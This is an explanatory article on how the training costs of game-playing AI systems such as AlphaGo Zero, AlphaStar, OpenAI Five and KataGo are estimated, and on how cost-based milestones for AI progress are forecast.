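# The cost of training game-playing AI, and how cost-based milestones are forecast

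## What is a cost-based milestone, and how is a training cost worked out?

Programs that learn to play games such as chess, Go and StarCraft have served for decades as tests of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Training one takes a lot of computing, so a developer's budget limits how strong the program can become. A cost-based milestone is a forecastable event defined by a capability and the most that training a program to reach it may cost.

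Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019), a set of standard definitions for people who write forecasting questions, includes a sample question on whether, by 2025, a superhuman agent for the strategy game StarCraft will have been trained with less than $10,000 of publicly available computing. The milestone combines a capability (superhuman play), a budget ($10,000) and a date (2025). An agent misses it if it loses to good humans, costs too much to train or arrives too late.

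Large surveys of AI researchers have used milestones without a training budget. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports when researchers expected 32 milestones to become "feasible", and the StarCraft item in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is to beat the best human players of StarCraft II at least half the time, given a video of the screen. A $100 million training run could meet that milestone just as well as a $100 one. The 2017 survey did mention cost in its definition of "high-level machine intelligence", which was machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But that is the cost of doing the work, and we can infer little from it about the cost of training the machine.

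One problem with milestones that have no cost limit is that a feat can be feasible without anyone having done it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the example of the game Angry Birds, where AI may already have been able to beat the best human players, but no large actor had put effort into it. A low budget cap helps because many more groups can afford to try, but it may also hurt because a laboratory with millions to spend has little reason to find out whether $10,000 would have been enough.

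### How a game system learns, and where the computing goes

In self-play training, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known example, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and started from random play. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end.

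Before each move, the program searches ahead. It follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and carries the estimate back up the line. It then repeats this from the current position, favouring moves that have done well so far or that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), a study of a small system of the same type, gives an example. The network may at first rate a move that wins a pawn above the others. The search then finds a dangerous reply, and more of the remaining visits go to a safer move. After a few hundred visits, their distribution across the moves is usually a better guide than the network's initial ratings.

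When the game ends, the program has a record of how the search spread its visits in each position (π) and of the final result (z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network's estimate v approaches the real result, the second shrinks as its move probabilities p approach those produced by the search, and the third penalizes very large parameters. The updated network then plays the next games, where its better predictions also improve the search.

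The computing therefore goes to four jobs: simulating the game, running the network to choose moves, searching ahead (which means running the network many more times) and updating the network. In board games, searching takes most of the computing. Braun's system made 300 search steps per move early in training and 800 later. It ran for 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, the graphics chips used for most AI training. In that time it made an estimated 100 billion search steps but trained on a position only 837 million times. Training on a position once takes about three times the arithmetic of running the network on it, so the search used roughly forty times as much arithmetic as the updates. AlphaZero also used most of its hardware to generate games, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, doing that job and 64 newer ones training the network.

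Running the network accounts for most of the training cost, so *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) measured the cost of training the Go program KataGo in network queries, counting queries to larger networks for more. This allowed a crude comparison between projects that used different hardware.

Training costs are split differently for video games. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, chose each action directly from its network without searching ahead, but a single game took about 20,000 decisions and was expensive to simulate. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) attributed roughly 30% of the spending to updating the network, 30% to running it during self-play, 30% to the ordinary processors that simulated the games and 10% to overhead. Their published compute total covers only the updating, so converting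 it directly into dollars leaves out about 70% of the cost.

### Units of compute and the two cost formulas

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store most non-whole numbers). Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a system. Because the totals are enormous, many papers count in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour for energy.

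Manufacturers quote a peak speed for each chip, in FLOP per second, but training runs fall well short of it because the chips spend time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs spread over many chips. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for ordinary processors. Self-play systems can easily do worse, since their GPUs also wait for the game code. When Braun limited the eight-GPU machine to 24 processor cores, a more efficient way of passing positions to the GPUs more than doubled the search speed.

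The last input is price-performance, the number of operations one dollar buys. For a renter, it depends on the chip's speed, the utilisation and the hourly price. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a general rate of about $2 an hour for an H100, a common data-centre GPU, with a range of $1.50 to $3.

There are two ways to put these together. Someone who knows what hardware a developer used, and for how long, can multiply:

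cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Someone who knows only the training compute has to work out the chip time first:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × price per unit of time

In an invented example, a game agent takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, or about 42 petaflop/s-days. The developer rents chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for $2 an hour and achieves 50% utilisation. Each chip then delivers 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run needs 7.2 million chip-seconds, or 2,000 chip-hours, and costs $4,000. The first formula gives the same cost for ten chips running for 200 hours at $2 an hour each. If utilisation falls to 20%, the run takes 5,000 chip-hours, costs $10,000 and is no longer under the cap.

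The FLOP figure is often the weak point. If developers don't report it, it can be estimated from the hardware and training time, or by counting operations from the network's design. The usual way to count is to take two operations per connection in the network, triple that to allow for learning, and multiply by the number of training examples. For a self-play system, this covers only the updates, so the operations the network performs during play have to be added separately. The two methods can agree closely. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, OpenAI got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting and 0.0058 from GPU time. But even the entries Epoch AI labels "Confident" have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. With that margin, the invented run would cost between about $1,300 and $12,000, so it could fall under or over a $10,000 cap.

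### Four figures that all go by the name of training cost

Published training costs for the same system can differ by a factor of ten or more even when none is wrong, because "training cost" can mean at least four different amounts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest treatment, calculating several of these amounts side by side for language models.

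The purchase price is what the hardware costs to buy. It matters to a developer who has to find the money up front, but it overstates the cost of one run, since the chips remain useful afterwards. The depreciated share is the part of their value that the chips lose during the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips arrive, and approximate the share like this:

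depreciated share ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the start of the run. The two figures can differ greatly. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they estimate $800 million to buy the hardware but only $40 million in depreciation and energy.

Replication cost is what an outsider would pay at public rental prices to repeat the training run that produced the system. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on depreciation. Cottier and colleagues expect the rental-based estimates to be too high for large developers, who usually own their chips or have private deals.

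Whole-project cost adds experiments, failed runs and staff to the cost of the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing in total as the final run alone, and that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost of the four models they studied. Researchers usually leave these items out because, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge, the final run is much easier to count. It can also be unclear what counts as the final run. OpenAI changed its Dota agent more than twenty times during training, carrying over what it had learned each time, and the published total leaves out everything before the last fresh start.

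The invented agent shows how much the four can differ. The table assumes that each chip, with its share of the server, costs $30,000, and that one researcher works on the project for half a year at $330,000 a year, the median pay in Cottier and colleagues' model.

| Figure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 10 chips × $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Depreciated share, before electricity | $30,000 × 2,000 ÷ 8,760 × 0.32 | about $2,200 |
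| Replication cost | 2,000 chip-hours × $2 | $4,000 |
| Whole-project cost | 1.2 to 4 × $4,000, plus $165,000 in pay | about $170,000 to $181,000 |

For a project this small, the researcher's pay far exceeds all other costs. The team behind an agent "trained for $4,000" may well have spent forty times that amount. Replication cost is still the most practical choice for a milestone with a budget, because anyone can check it from published details and it does not depend on the developer's discounts. The reference to publicly available computing in Parallel's sample question also supports this choice.

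### Operations needed and price per operation

The cost of reaching a fixed capability is the product of two numbers:

cost = operations needed × price per operation

Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed, and cheaper computing reduces the price of each operation. In the invented example, halving both lowers the cost from $4,000 to $1,000. Hernandez and Brown (2020) stress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that these two gains multiply.

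If each number falls at a steady rate, so does the cost. Let the operations needed halve every h1 months and the price per operation every h2 months. After t months the cost is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h1) × 2^(−t/h2) = C(0) × 2^(−t × (1/h1 + 1/h2))

and the cost therefore has a halving time h that satisfies

1/h = 1/h1 + 1/h2

If the two halving times are 12 and 24 months, the cost halves every 8 months. The combined halving time is always shorter than either one, and the faster trend affects it more.

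Image recognition provides a rough check on the formula. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites findings that the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, halved every nine months, while the price-performance of GPUs doubled about every two years. The formula combines these rates to give a cost that halves every 6.5 months. The dollar cost of reaching that accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every 6.3 months.

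The match is probably a little lucky, because the price per operation depends on more than the chips. Hernandez and Brown note that dollar costs also reflect competition between cloud providers and how well engineers use the hardware. Entrants in one public contest cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. For the same accuracy, Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in the operations needed, over four years. Some gains also belong to both factors. Braun's chess system ran its network about 30% faster with the chip's eight-bit arithmetic than with sixteen-bit, but only after a redesign that let the network tolerate the rounding.

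A forecaster can fix the capability and track its falling cost, or fix the budget and track how much more it buys each year. Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given performance the access effect, since more people can afford it, and the rising performance from a given budget the performance effect. Both come from the same improvements. For the StarCraft milestone, a forecaster can ask when the cost of a superhuman agent will drop below $10,000, or when the best agent that $10,000 can buy will become superhuman. Both questions should have the same answer.

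The access version needs a starting price, which doesn't exist until someone has built a superhuman agent. The trend after that first success may also differ from the trend before it. Hernandez and Brown suspect that methods often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. They suggest that DQN, DeepMind's 2013 method for playing Atari games, could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go at AlphaGo's level. A record that begins with AlphaGo leaves out that reduction in compute.

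## What did the landmark game-playing systems cost to train?

DeepMind and OpenAI published training times, game counts and some hardware details for their best-known systems, but not what the training cost. Most of the dollar figures are outsiders' estimates, based on guesses about how many chips a developer used and what those chips would have cost to rent. Two careful estimates can easily differ by a factor of four.

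### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned Go purely by self-play. After 36 hours of training it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind's announcement (2017) included a chart of the power its Go programs consumed, with four TPUs for AlphaGo Zero and 48 for the version that beat Lee. The four TPUs ran the finished program during games, so they are part of its test-time compute, and we can infer little about training from them. Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), however, reported that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero on one machine with four TPUs, which made training look remarkably cheap.

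In the blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), Dan Huang showed that one machine could not have been enough. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move in self-play, so a single machine could make at most 648,000 moves in 72 hours. DeepMind reported 4.9 million complete games. Huang assumed an average of 211 moves per game and worked backwards:

4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ≈ 115,000 machine-hours

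115,000 machine-hours ÷ 72 hours ≈ 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs

6,380 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 ≈ $3.0 million

One machine would have needed about 13 years. The $6.50 was Google's hourly rental price for a TPU in March 2018, so this estimates what it would cost to replicate the training. Huang left out the 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs that updated the network because they cost little by comparison. The inferred number of TPUs is at least in the right range, since DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, used 5,000 of them for self-play.

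DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days, over which it played 29 million games. Its network had twice as many layers, so Huang doubled the thinking time per move. The same method then gives a cost of $35.4 million, about twelve times that of the three-day run.

The TPU price is the weakest part of Huang's estimate. Google rented out its third-generation TPUs by the four-chip board, and the $6.50 rate for the second generation was probably for a board as well. If so, Huang's totals, which apply that rate to each chip, are four times too high, and the two runs would have cost about $750,000 and $8.8 million.

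We can check the larger figure against the training compute. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. AI Impacts, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, lists a peak speed of 45 × 10^12 FLOP per second for a second-generation TPU chip. At 33% utilisation, the run would take about 3 million chip-hours, compared with Huang's 5.4 million. Those 3 million chip-hours would cost $19.5 million if $6.50 an hour rents a chip and $4.9 million if it rents a board. Replicating the 40-day run in 2018 would therefore have cost between $5 million and $35 million, and the lower half of that range is more likely.

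Carey quotes a report in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo Zero trained on hardware that had cost the company as much as $35 million and that other DeepMind projects also used. Hassabis was giving the hardware's purchase price, so the match with Huang's total is a coincidence. The price is also uncertain. Nature's news report *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* gives his estimate as $25 million and applies it to the four TPUs, which would make them more than $6 million each. Spread over Huang's 6,380 TPUs, $25–35 million comes to between $3,900 and $5,500 per chip, which is much more believable.

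OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the hardware used for the largest training runs of the time cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. AlphaGo Zero was one of those runs, so this estimate is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's figure unless he was counting a shared pool of machines, only some of which worked on Go at any one time.

Under the depreciation formula that Cottier and colleagues use, $35 million of hardware working for 40 days loses only about $1.2 million of its value:

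$35 million × 960 hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32 ≈ $1.2 million

That leaves out electricity, but it is still a small fraction of either $35 million figure.

Carey's own estimate, including the experiments before the final run, is about $10 million, which is where the ranges from his two methods meet. In the first, he started from the hardware price, made allowances for other projects and for costs such as electricity, and got $10–30 million. In the second, he started from the $35 million rental figure and guessed that computing cost Google a tenth of what it charged the public. The final run would then have cost around $3 million, and the whole experiment $3–10 million.

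This figure covers the whole project except salaries, and neither method of estimating it is very reliable. The first counts a large part of the machines' purchase price as spent, although DeepMind kept them. The tenfold discount in the second is a guess, and Cottier and colleagues' later comparison suggests a factor of about two. But Carey may have started from a rental figure that was four times too high, in which case a large discount would correct for the error.

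### AlphaZero

AlphaZero followed in December 2017, adding chess and the Japanese game shogi to Go. DeepMind reported the hardware used to train it, so the number of chips is known. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours using 5,000 of Google's chips. That is how long AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but the full chess training run took nine hours.

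The first-generation TPUs that played the games have no rental price because Google kept them for its own use. Applying the rate that Huang used, $6.50 an hour, to each of the 5,064 chips gives about $296,000 for the nine-hour run and $132,000 for the four hours it took to pass Stockfish. If that rate was for four chips, the figures fall to about $74,000 and $33,000. These are only loosely replication costs, because an outsider would have had to use different chips.

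A published total usually covers all the training the developer chose to run, but a milestone such as "stronger than Stockfish" requires only the training needed to pass that level. Here that took four of the nine hours. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero needed only half of its three-day run, or about $1.5 million at Huang's prices, to pass the version that beat Lee.

### AlphaStar, and whether a TPU is a chip or a board

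DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, reached Grandmaster level in 2019, which is the game's highest league. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, estimated what it would cost an independent researcher to repeat the training. They used the hardware description published by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which gives 12 agents, each with 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, or 1,056 hours:

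12 agents × 32 TPUs × 1,056 hours × $8 = $3,244,032

The Register (2019) had published exactly the same total three years earlier. Agarwal and colleagues describe the 32 TPUs as chips, but the $8 rate is for eight cores, which is a board of four third-generation TPU chips with two cores each. If DeepMind had used 32 chips per agent, each agent would have needed only eight boards, and the whole league would have cost about $811,000.

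A "TPU" in the AlphaStar paper is a board with eight cores, so the $3.24 million figure needs no correction. The paper says each agent used 16 devices with eight cores each to run the network during games, and a learner with 128 cores to update it. That makes 256 cores across 32 TPUs, or eight per TPU. The full league had 384 boards, or 1,536 chips.

Confusion between TPU chips and boards has also affected estimates of AlphaStar's training compute. The blog post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) estimates 2.02 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 420 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each TPU and 33% utilisation. A commenter objected that the post had mixed up chips and boards, and gave 6 × 10^22 FLOP as the correct figure. That figure treats each of the 384 TPUs as a single chip with a peak speed of 123 × 10^12 FLOP per second, as listed by AI Impacts. The TPUs were in fact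 boards with four chips each, so the original estimate was right. Using the AI Impacts speed for all four chips raises the total slightly, to about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The comments under the post also discuss an older estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times higher. It was based on DeepMind's description of an earlier version of AlphaStar and the assumption that 600 agents each trained on 16 TPUs for 14 days. The post's author thinks this is a misreading, because most of the 600 were frozen copies that served as opponents. The final version also produced almost 900 players from only 12 agents in training.

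StarCraft needed those extra agents because its strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a program that only plays itself may cycle through them without improving. Three of the 12 were the main agents that later played against people, one for each race in the game. Three quarters of the $3.24 million therefore went to training the other nine, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

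The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active players, but the best professionals could still beat them. The agents had already reached the top 0.5% after 27 days, when training had cost about $2 million. Agarwal and colleagues' estimate excludes the cost of tuning, evaluation, and the ordinary processors that ran the game.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner and colleagues report that training it took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. They give no dollar figure, but they describe a second run that allows a rough estimate of the cost.

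After the match, OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch using only the final design. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute and won more than 98% of its games against the original. Its batch size implies that 512 GPUs updated the network, or about 676,000 GPU-hours over the 55 days from 18 May to 12 July. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, the updates cost about $1 million. Updates accounted for roughly 30% of the spending, so all of Rerun would have cost about $3.4 million.

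If the GPUs worked at the same rate in the original run, its updates took about 3.5 million GPU-hours and cost $5.2 million, bringing the total to about $17 million. Those GPU-hours imply an average of 800 GPUs over the 180 days of actual training, within the paper's range of roughly 512 to 1,536. The assumed price is the largest source of error, since a developer with a discount might have paid half as much.

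Both $3.4 million and $17 million are replication costs. Repeating what OpenAI did, including months of training on older versions of the game and of the network, would cost $17 million. Training an equally strong agent with the design already known would cost $3.4 million. The lower figure is usually the relevant one for a cost-based milestone, because the rules are based on the cost of a successful run, not the cost of discovering how to do it. But nobody could have started with Rerun, because its design, as Berner and colleagues point out, came from the lessons of the original ten months.

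Counting only the compute used to update the network, which is all that OpenAI Five's published figure covers, AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP, or one and a half times as much as OpenAI Five. AlphaStar's usual figure of 2 × 10^23 FLOP is three times OpenAI Five's because it includes all the TPUs, half of which ran the network during games.

### The cost of running the game

FLOP counts miss nearly all of the work of running the game itself, much of which is not floating-point arithmetic. In a board game this work is small, because updating the position after a move takes almost no computing. Dota 2, a commercial video game, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code for its rules, and its engine calculates 30 frames for every second of play, although OpenAI Five acted only on every fourth. This code branches between many different cases, so it suits ordinary processors much better than GPUs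 or TPUs. OpenAI ran the games at half their normal speed because it could then run slightly more than twice as many at once.

The game accounts for a larger share of the total cost as the network gets cheaper. If a better method had cut the cost of running and updating OpenAI Five's network to a tenth, with the same number of games, the network's cost would have fallen from 60% of the original bill to 6%. The game's 30% and the 10% for overhead would have remained. The FLOP count would have fallen tenfold, but the total cost would have fallen only to 46% of the original, and the game would have made up about two thirds of it. A forecaster who predicts dollar costs by extending a trend in FLOP can therefore be far too optimistic about video games.

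The processors that ran AlphaStar's matches also add about $1.1 million to its estimated replication cost, raising it from $3.2 million to about $4.3 million. Vinyals and colleagues ran 16,000 matches at a time for each agent, on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each. For 12 agents over 44 days, that makes about 53 million core-hours (a core-hour is one core used for one hour). The estimate assumes a price of two cents per core-hour, because DeepMind used interruptible machines, which cloud companies sell at a discount.

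These systems would have cost much more to train if they had learned from the images on the screen. OpenAI Five received the state of the game as lists of numbers. Berner and colleagues considered it infeasible to render every frame of every training game, since this would have required many times more computing. AlphaStar also received a list of units and a simplified map. The StarCraft milestone in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* requires a system that plays from video, so AlphaStar's cost is a poor guide to what meeting that milestone would have cost in 2019.

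Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. It improved a very large table of strategies by playing against itself on a supercomputer, and needed no neural network or GPUs. The project used about 25 million core-hours, roughly half of them for experiments and evaluation. AlphaStar used twice as many core-hours just to run StarCraft. Libratus's core-hours would have cost about $500,000 at two cents each, or about $1.25 million at an undiscounted five cents. These figures cover computing for the whole project but exclude salaries, so they are not directly comparable with Huang's or Agarwal and colleagues' totals.

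### The estimates side by side

| System | Year | Hardware | Duration | Cost estimate | Type of cost | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | 2017 | Supercomputer processors, about 25 million core-hours | Several months | $0.5 million | Whole project, computing only | Could be 2.5 times higher, depending on the price per core-hour |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 2017 | About 6,380 TPUs (inferred) | 3 days | $3.0 million | Replication cost | Probably 4 times too high |
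| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 2017 | About 5,700 TPUs (inferred) | 40 days | $35.4 million | Replication cost | Probably 4 to 7 times too high |
| AlphaGo Zero, hardware | 2017 | Machines shared with other projects | Not applicable | $25–35 million | Purchase price | Unknown share used for Go |
| AlphaGo Zero, with experiments | 2017 | As above | Not stated | $10 million | Whole project, computing only | A factor of 3 either way |
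| AlphaZero, chess | 2017 | 5,000 first-generation and 64 second-generation TPUs | 9 hours | $0.3 million | Replication cost at a borrowed price | Probably 4 times too high |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 384 TPU boards and about 50,000 processor cores | 44 days | $3.2 million, or $4.3 million with processors | Replication cost | Less than a factor of 2 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Up to 1,536 GPUs for updates, plus GPUs and processors for play | 180 days within 10 months | $17 million | Replication cost | A factor of 2 either way |
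| Rerun of OpenAI Five | 2019 | 512 GPUs for updates, plus GPUs and processors for play | 55 days | $3.4 million | Replication cost | A factor of 2 either way |

AlphaStar has the most reliable cost estimate, because its developer described the hardware in detail and the price used was for that same hardware. The estimate for the long AlphaGo Zero run, $35 million, is the least reliable, although it may be the best-known figure in the table.

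When Carey wrote in 2018, AlphaGo Zero was the largest AI experiment on record. The largest training runs are now for language models and cost far more. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shows the most expensive run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4 at $40 million in depreciation and energy, so the record is around $400 million. AlphaStar cost $3.2 million at rental prices. If those prices were twice the developer's own costs, AlphaStar cost about $1.6 million in depreciation and energy, and the record run cost about 250 times as much.

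Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a hundred times AlphaStar's total. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 AI chips and their hardware costs billions of dollars, compared with the $25–35 million that Hassabis gave for the machines behind AlphaGo Zero.

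## How far has the price of superhuman Go and chess fallen?

Go has the clearest record of a falling price for one ability, because several groups repeated DeepMind's work after 2017 and published their trained networks, so anyone can play them against each other. Two of these projects, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and David Wu's KataGo, trained on the same chip, NVIDIA's V100, so we can compare their training compute in GPU-days (one GPU running for one day) without adjusting for better hardware.

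At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, the same rate as for OpenAI Five's GPUs, a V100 costs $36 a day. A different rate would change the dollar figures but not the ratios between them. Most tests of strength use the Elo rating scale, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

### From 2,000 GPUs to 28

DeepMind did not release its code or networks, so other groups had to train their own. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) largely followed AlphaZero's published recipe, using 2,000 V100s to play games and eight more to update the network. It reports superhuman play after nine days, or about 18,000 GPU-days and $650,000. The run lasted 16 days, but the final network comes from slightly before the end. Wu counts 13 to 14 days of training for that network, or about 27,000 GPU-days and $970,000. Replicating AlphaGo Zero's three-day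 run at 2018 prices would have cost between $750,000 and $3 million, so ELF OpenGo was at best a few times cheaper.

ELF OpenGo produced the best evidence of superhuman play by an open program. It won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, with 50 seconds per move for the program and no time limit for the humans. However, the network that played them was an early prototype. Tian and colleagues changed its code during training, so nobady can reproduce it, and they don't give enough training details to estimate its cost. They estimate that the final network is about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

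*Minigo*, a case study of another replication, reports ten days of training on 800 of Google's Cloud TPUs. At Google's 2018 price of $6.50 an hour per TPU, this would cost about $1.2 million. The resulting program played evenly against Leela Zero, which got its computing for free.

Leela Zero's volunteers generated self-play games on their own computers, and the project took more than a year to reach the top level. In 2018, one of its networks lost to ELF OpenGo's prototype by 980 games to 18, but its last networks were stronger than ELF OpenGo's final network. Nobody has a count of the GPU-days, but Wu roughly estimates from network queries that Leela Zero needed ten times as much computing as KataGo to reach the same strength. On V100s, that would be about 5,000 GPU-days, or $185,000. The true figure is probably higher, because Leela Zero also learned from games played by ELF OpenGo's networks,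 and Wu did not count the cost of those games.

KataGo's main run, in May and June 2019, used at most 28 V100 GPUs for 19 days, a total of about 513 GPU-days, or $18,500. The final network then won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo's final network, a lead of about 69 Elo points, with both programs making 1,600 search steps per move. KataGo had reached the same strength for about one fiftieth of the price.

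Passing the human level cost even less. Wu also rates KataGo's network after 7.5 days as superhuman, although it was about 330 points weaker than ELF OpenGo. Based on the number of GPUs in use at each stage, training it took about 190 GPU-days, or $7,000. If Parallel's sample question had been about Go instead of StarCraft, the answer would probably have been yes by June 2019.

### Where KataGo's savings came from

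Wu measured the value of six changes to AlphaZero's method by leaving each one out of a training run of about two days. Each result is the factor by which training had to increase for the program to reach the same rating without the change.

The first change varies the search effort between moves (a factor of 1.37). A self-play program needs many games to learn to predict who will win, because each game provides only one result. It also needs deep searches to learn to choose moves, because a shallow search rarely improves on the network's first guess. AlphaZero used the same number of search steps on every move. KataGo made a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, and trained only on the positions with a full search. After the first two days, full searches took 1,000 steps and quick ones took 200, an average of 400 per move. Wu also tried several fixed numbers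 of steps between 100 and 600, and all did worse.

Forced playouts with policy target pruning (1.25) help the program discover unexpected moves. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search sometimes tries a move that the network would have ignored. A good move can still look bad at first, and the search then drops it. KataGo guarantees each move that the search has tried a minimum number of steps:

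minimum steps = √(2 × P × N)

Here P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the number of search steps so far. A move with a 1% probability gets at least four of the first 1,000 steps. Most of these moves are bad, but the network trains on how the search spread its steps, so it would normally learn to favor them. KataGo therefore subtracts the extra steps from the record before training, unless the move turned out to be good.

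Global pooling (1.60) changes the network itself. The networks in these programs process the board in small neighbourhoods, so information travels slowly across it. KataGo's network also calculates averages and maximums over the whole board at several stages and feeds them back into the local calculations. This helps with ko, a rule about recapturing stones that makes the best move in one corner depend on threats elsewhere.

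KataGo also predicts the opponent's reply (1.30). It never uses this prediction in play, but training on it improves the rest of the network.

The largest single saving, a factor of 1.65, came from training the program to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board at the end. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, it can learn from the result only that something went wrong. A map of who owned each point shows where its prediction failed, so it needs fewer games to correct the mistake.

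Finally, KataGo receives some game-specific inputs, such as how close each group of stones is to capture (1.55, including two small shortcuts for finishing games). One input marks ladders, which are long forced capturing sequences. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of between five and six unexplained. Wu suspects that some of the techniques become more valuable later in training than a two-day run can show, and that differences in engineering account for some of the rest. The published totals suggest that less searching also explains part of the gap. ELF OpenGo played about 20 million games with 1,600 search steps per move, while KataGo played 4.2 million games with about 400, which reduces the searching by a factor of 15 to 20. KataGo also started with a small network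 and did not switch to one of ELF OpenGo's size until 7.5 days into the run, so many of its search steps took less computation.

In *OLIVAW*, Norelli and Panconesi (2021) object that KataGo's game-specific training targets bring human knowledge back into the method. KataGo's four general techniques cut the training compute it needs by a factor of 3.6, and its two Go-specific techniques cut it by a factor of 2.6. A milestone that required learning from the bare rules would therefore cost more to meet. Removing the Go-specific inputs alone would raise KataGo's price from $18,500 to about $29,000, assuming that their factor of 1.55 holds for the whole run.

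### The price of a fixed strength fell while spending rose

KataGo's own records cover three major runs, and each later run passed the previous run's final strength with less computing. The first run took seven days in February 2019 and produced a network that was at best barely superhuman. The second passed that network's strength after three and a half days. The third began in December 2019 and took 12 to 14 days to pass the second.

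| Training run | Hardware | Days | V100 GPU-days | Cost at $36 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, final network | 2,008 V100s | 13–14 | 27,000 | $970,000 |
| KataGo, first run | Up to 35 V100s | 7 | Up to 245 | Up to $8,800 |
| KataGo, second run, to pass the first | Up to 28 V100s | 3.5 | About 80 | $3,000 |
| KataGo, second run, complete | Up to 28 V100s | 19 | 513 | $18,500 |
| KataGo, third run, to pass the second | 28 V100s | 12–14 | 336–392 | $12,000–14,000 |
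| KataGo, third run, complete | 28–46 V100s | 157 | 6,730 | $242,000 |
| KataGo, volunteer run, network from 2022 | Third run plus volunteers' computers | Not applicable | At least 15,900 | At least $570,000 |

The total for the third run is 13 times that of the second, even though the method had become more efficient. Wu could have stopped after two weeks with a program as good as the previous one, but continued for another five months to get a much stronger one. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that superhuman Go was becoming more expensive.

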